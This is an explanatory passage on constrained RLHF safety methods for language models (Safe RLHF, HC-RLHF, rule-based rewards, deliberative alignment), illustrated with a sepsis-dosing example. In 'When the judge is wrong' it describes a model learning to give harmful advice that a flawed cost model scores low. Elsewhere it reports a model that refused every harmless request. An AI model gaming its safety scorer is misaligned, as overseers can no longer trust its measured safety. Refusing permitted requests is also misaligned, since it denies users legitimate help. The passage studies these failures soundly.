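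### State, action and reward in a language model

| Part | Sepsis model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | The patient's condition in a four-hour window | The prompt and every token written so far |
| Action | One of 25 dose combinations | The next token |
| Transition | The patient responds, with some uncertainty | The new token joins the text |
| Reward | SOFA, lactate and survival | A score for the finished response |

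A language model's state includes the conversation so far, so a requirement about sudden changes may need no extra feature. Suppose a doctor asks the model for a vasopressor dose. If the prompt gives the current dose, the cost function can penalise a response that changes it sharply. If the prompt omits the current dose, the model can't tell whether its recommendation is a sudden change, just as a sepsis policy can't if its state lacks the previous dose.

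Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* that developers usually treat the whole response as a single action. The reward then covers one response at a time, so a harm that appears three messages later can't lower the value of an earlier answer.

Developers have less control over safety in the stages before reinforcement learning. Pretraining compares the predicted token with the actual one, whether or not the text is safe, so developers influence it mainly by choosing the text. In supervised fine-tuning, they can supply responses that meet the safety requirement, but the model's own responses are scored only in reinforcement learning.

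Nobody can write a formula for a good response, so developers train a second network, the reward model, on human comparisons. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $R(x,y)$, and the difference between two scores predicts which response people prefer:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Scores of 3 and 1 predict that 88% of people would choose the first response. The language model $\pi$ then learns to maximise the score while staying close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before this stage:

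$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The second term is a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, like the one that keeps some sepsis policies close to doctors' behaviour. Without it, the model tends to produce odd, badly written text that still scores well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

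### A separate cost model: Safe RLHF

A single score has to cover both helpfulness and safety. If someone asks how to commit a crime, a detailed plan is both more helpful and more harmful, and annotators have to decide for themselves which matters more. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated the two judgements and made safety a constraint.

Annotators first marked each response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. They then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Agreement between annotators was 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

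The helpfulness rankings train the reward model, and the safety data train a cost model $C(x,y)$. For a pair in which $y_1$ is the more harmful response, the cost model's loss is:

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_1) - C(y_2)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_1 C(y_1)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_2 C(y_2)\big)$$

The label $s$ is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a safe one. The first part teaches the model to rank the pair. The other two push the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of safe ones below it, which makes the limit meaningful.

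Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. They considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[C(x,y)\right] + d \le 0$$

They set $d$ to 0 in the first round of training and to 3 in the next two, so the average cost then had to be −3 or lower. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ enforces the limit, as in the constrained methods for robots, but its update works on a logarithmic scale:

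$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\left(\mathbb{E}[C] + d\right)$$

In the first round, $\lambda = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, so an average cost of 5 raises the multiplier to about 1.05. The multiplier can become very small but never negative.

The experiment started with Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and ran three rounds. From the second round on, researchers also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. On the evaluation prompts, human annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. In human comparisons, the model's Elo rating, a score computed from wins and losses, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means it would win about 89% of comparisons with the original on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

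Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one objective at the expense of the other, and even the best moderate ones, 1 and 2, did worse than the adaptive multiplier. Training on single overall preferences improved harmlessness far less. These comparisons are fairly convincing evidence that the separate cost matters. No one can conclude the same about the sepsis penalty, because the ablation that would test it is missing.

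The 14 categories are a poor fit for a derived safety requirement. None covers an abrupt change in a drug dose, so a hospital would have to write its own category and collect its own labels. The method also handles only single exchanges.

### Constrained tuning in 2025 and 2026

A model trained with a limit on its average cost may exceed that limit on new prompts. Even if it stays within the limit, a few of its responses may still be very harmful.

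Chittepu and colleagues addressed the first gap in 2025 with a method called HC-RLHF. Training uses a stricter limit than the real one, with a margin that grows with the spread of the costs. The finished model then takes a test on prompts kept back from training. If the $m$ responses have mean cost $\bar C$ and standard deviation $s$, the model passes only if an upper confidence bound is within the limit $\tau$:

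$$\bar C + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m} \le \tau$$

Suppose the costs of 4,000 test responses have a standard deviation of 10, the limit is 0, and $\delta$, the permitted chance of approving an unsafe model, is 0.1. The margin is then about 0.2. A model with an average cost of −0.5 passes, but one with an average cost of −0.1 fails, and in that case the procedure returns no model. The measurable version of R0 also combines a limit with a required level of confidence.

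In 30 trials with $\delta$ set to 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. This result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, so it only just supports the guaranteed maximum of 10%. In a separate comparison with one run per limit, HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF met 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12.

The second gap is that a limit on average cost can still allow very high costs in a few cases, as with large dose changes concentrated in a few patients. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the whole distribution of costs with that of the reference model. They sort both sets of costs from lowest to highest, compare them rank by rank, and require the improvements to add up to a set amount. Designers can give more weight to improvements at the high-cost end.

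The table shows results for a model with 3 billion parameters. The last column shows results on HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts not used in training, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Version | Safe responses, judged by the training cost model | Wins and losses against Safe RLHF on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety tuning | 55% | 11.5% and 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
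| Equal weight on all costs | 92% | 38.0% and 39.8% |
| Weight only on the highest costs | 97% | 28.6% and 24.9% |
| Weight rising exponentially with cost | 96% | 28.0% and 19.9% |

Comparing the whole distribution made no difference by itself. Giving extra weight to the worst responses helped, but the advantage is much less clear with the independent judge, and for the version that counts only the highest costs it is smaller than the variation between training runs. That version was also less helpful than Safe RLHF and had a higher average cost. The constraint adds up improvements without subtracting deteriorations, so a model could satisfy it through large gains on ordinary responses even if its worst responses got worse, although the researchers report that such deteriorations typically shrink towards zero during training.

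Part of the gain in safety may come from tuning for helpfulness rather than from the constraint. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), a model tuned only for helpfulness beat the untuned model on harmlessness in 60.7% of comparisons. Safe RLHF reached 76.5%, and the paper's own method reached 82.1%. The fair baseline for a safety constraint is therefore the model tuned only for helpfulness.

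Some developers have gone back to simpler training. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) reports that supervised losses with no cost model can match or beat reinforcement learning for safety tuning. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use such a loss in *BSO*. Their method swaps a pair's labels if people preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, and drops pairs in which both are unsafe. It still needs a penalty weight. In tests of weights from 5 to 50, 30 gave the best balance between safety and helpfulness. Lower weights left too many unsafe responses, and weights of 40 or more made the model less helpful without making it safer.

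### Rewards computed from written rules

A cost model learns what "harmful" means from thousands of labels, so changing the definition means collecting new ones. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe an alternative developed at OpenAI. They split a written policy into simple statements that are true or false of a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A grader, which is another language model, estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true. The total reward is:

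$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

The policy determines which of two responses should rank higher, and a short calculation finds weights $w_i$ that produce this order. The researchers labelled only 518 responses by hand, to tune the grader's instructions. Human evaluators then compared three models:

| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests answered |
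|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| Written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Mu and colleagues favour the rules because they give the best balance. But a combined score gives equal weight to refusing a harmless question and giving an unsafe answer, while a hazard analysis might weight them differently. On 790 unsafe prompts from real users, three automated judges found unsafe content in 4.0% to 4.8% of responses from the rule-trained model and 0.2% to 1.2% of responses from the model trained with human labels. If the unsafe answers could injure someone, the model trained with human labels may be the better choice, despite its refusals of harmless questions.

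Training on human labels can also go badly wrong. The first model the team trained this way refused every harmless request in the evaluation, yet had a perfect safety score. The comparison data contained too few examples in which a refusal ranked low.

A rule on dose changes needs no grader if the language model has to give its dose in a fixed format, because a program can then subtract the current dose and apply the penalty exactly. Developers already train reasoning models this way on tasks with checkable answers. But the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) warns that, for some models, random or incorrect rewards can work as well as correct ones. Developers should therefore train a comparison model with a meaningless reward before crediting an improvement to the rule.

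### Putting the requirement in the text

Since the state is text, developers can also write the requirement into it, for example "never recommend a change of more than 0.7 mcg/kg/min in one step". This differs from adding the previous dose to the sepsis model, which supplies a fact that a penalty can use. The written requirement affects the response only as far as earlier training has made the model follow instructions, and no cost is added if the model ignores it.

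*Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) argues that retraining is often costly when rules change frequently. It instead has a fixed model reason about the current rules before it answers, so the rules can change without retraining. The aim is to satisfy as many behavioural rules as possible while keeping the risk of breaking a safety rule within a set limit.

Deliberative alignment trains this reasoning into the model. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes how a capable model receives a prompt with the relevant safety policy and writes out its reasoning and a response. Developers then train the target model to produce the same reasoning and response from the prompt alone. The trained model can then restate the relevant rule in its reasoning before it answers, which makes the rule part of the state even though nobody put it in the prompt. The quality of the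 examples depends on the first model, and larger first models gave fewer harmful responses.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that deliberative alignment, which combines supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, outperformed earlier methods. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) adds a reward that penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity. This training judges the model's answer, whereas older training taught the model to decide whether to refuse. The model can therefore explain which household chemicals are dangerous to mix without giving instructions for making a poison. In experiments and in a comparison of GPT-5 with the earlier o3, the new training improved safety on ambiguous requests like this, made the remaining failures less severe and increased helpfulness. The developer ran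 these comparisons itself and changed both the reasoning and the reward, so they don't isolate the effect of the written policy.

### When the judge is wrong

In Safe RLHF, the cost model classified 95.6% of test responses correctly in the first round, but only about 85% in the later rounds, which included deliberately provocative prompts. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and the cost model correctly classifies about 86% of the harmful responses and 86% of the safe ones. It would miss about 7 harmful responses and flag about 133 safe ones.

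Training makes such errors more serious because it favours whatever gets a low cost. If the cost model gives a low cost to harmful advice in a polite tone, the language model can learn to produce such advice. Evaluating the language model with the same cost model would not reveal this, so the human judgements behind the 2.45% figure are better evidence than the 97% in the table above. Graders have the same weakness. The largest grader used by Mu and colleagues classified 93.6% of statements correctly, and the smallest only 43.8%.

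Supporters reply that a constraint makes gaming harder. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) argues that an agent can't benefit from a high reward if it has to break a safety limit to get it. This holds only for violations that the cost model detects. The held-out test in HC-RLHF doesn't rule out undetected violations, because its guarantee covers the cost model's score and assumes that users' prompts stay similar to those in the test.

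*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) points out that the usual mathematical guarantees for training with a multiplier may not cover the last model produced, which is the one developers deploy. A practical response is to test that model on new prompts.

### How old behaviour survives

The KL term protects the model's fluency, and it protects unwanted habits in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues give a formula for the best policy under the KL term. For one safe and one unsafe response that are equally helpful, with a penalty $C$ on the unsafe one, it reduces to a rule about odds:

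$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}} = \frac{p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}\; e^{-C/\beta}$$

$p$ is the probability of the unsafe response, before and after tuning, when the only two options are a safe response and an unsafe one. The penalty lowers this probability but never makes it zero. The table uses a penalty of 1.

| Unsafe response before tuning | After tuning, $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
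|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55% | 5.7% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.07% | 0.0005% |

The result depends heavily on the model's behaviour before tuning. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* supports this for reasoning models, attributing the unsafe behaviour that remains after training to the base model. Dai and colleagues repeated the tuning, using each round's model as the reference for the next. At $\beta = 0.5$, this would reduce the 90% to 55%, then 14%, then 2%.

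Later training can also undo the safety tuning, because the cost model and the multiplier act only during the safety stage. If a hospital then fine-tunes the model on its own discharge letters, the new loss contains no safety term, and the model can become less safe as a side effect. Someone could also remove the safe behaviour on purpose. Dai and colleagues warn that their published data could be used to train a model to be harmful.

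Even before any further training, a safety-tuned model can do well on its training examples and worse on new ones. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety tuning still suffers from severe overfitting. The success rates above describe models straight after safety tuning, and don't show how much of that safety would remain after training for another purpose. Developers making a safety case would need to repeat the held-out test after every update.

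Developers who rely on these methods also use other safeguards. Dai and colleagues recommend checks before and after the model responds. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text, without changing its parameters, so developers can reapply the method after the model is updated. For a limit on dose changes, the program that computes the penalty in training can also check every recommendation once the model is in use, and further training of the language model can't weaken that check.
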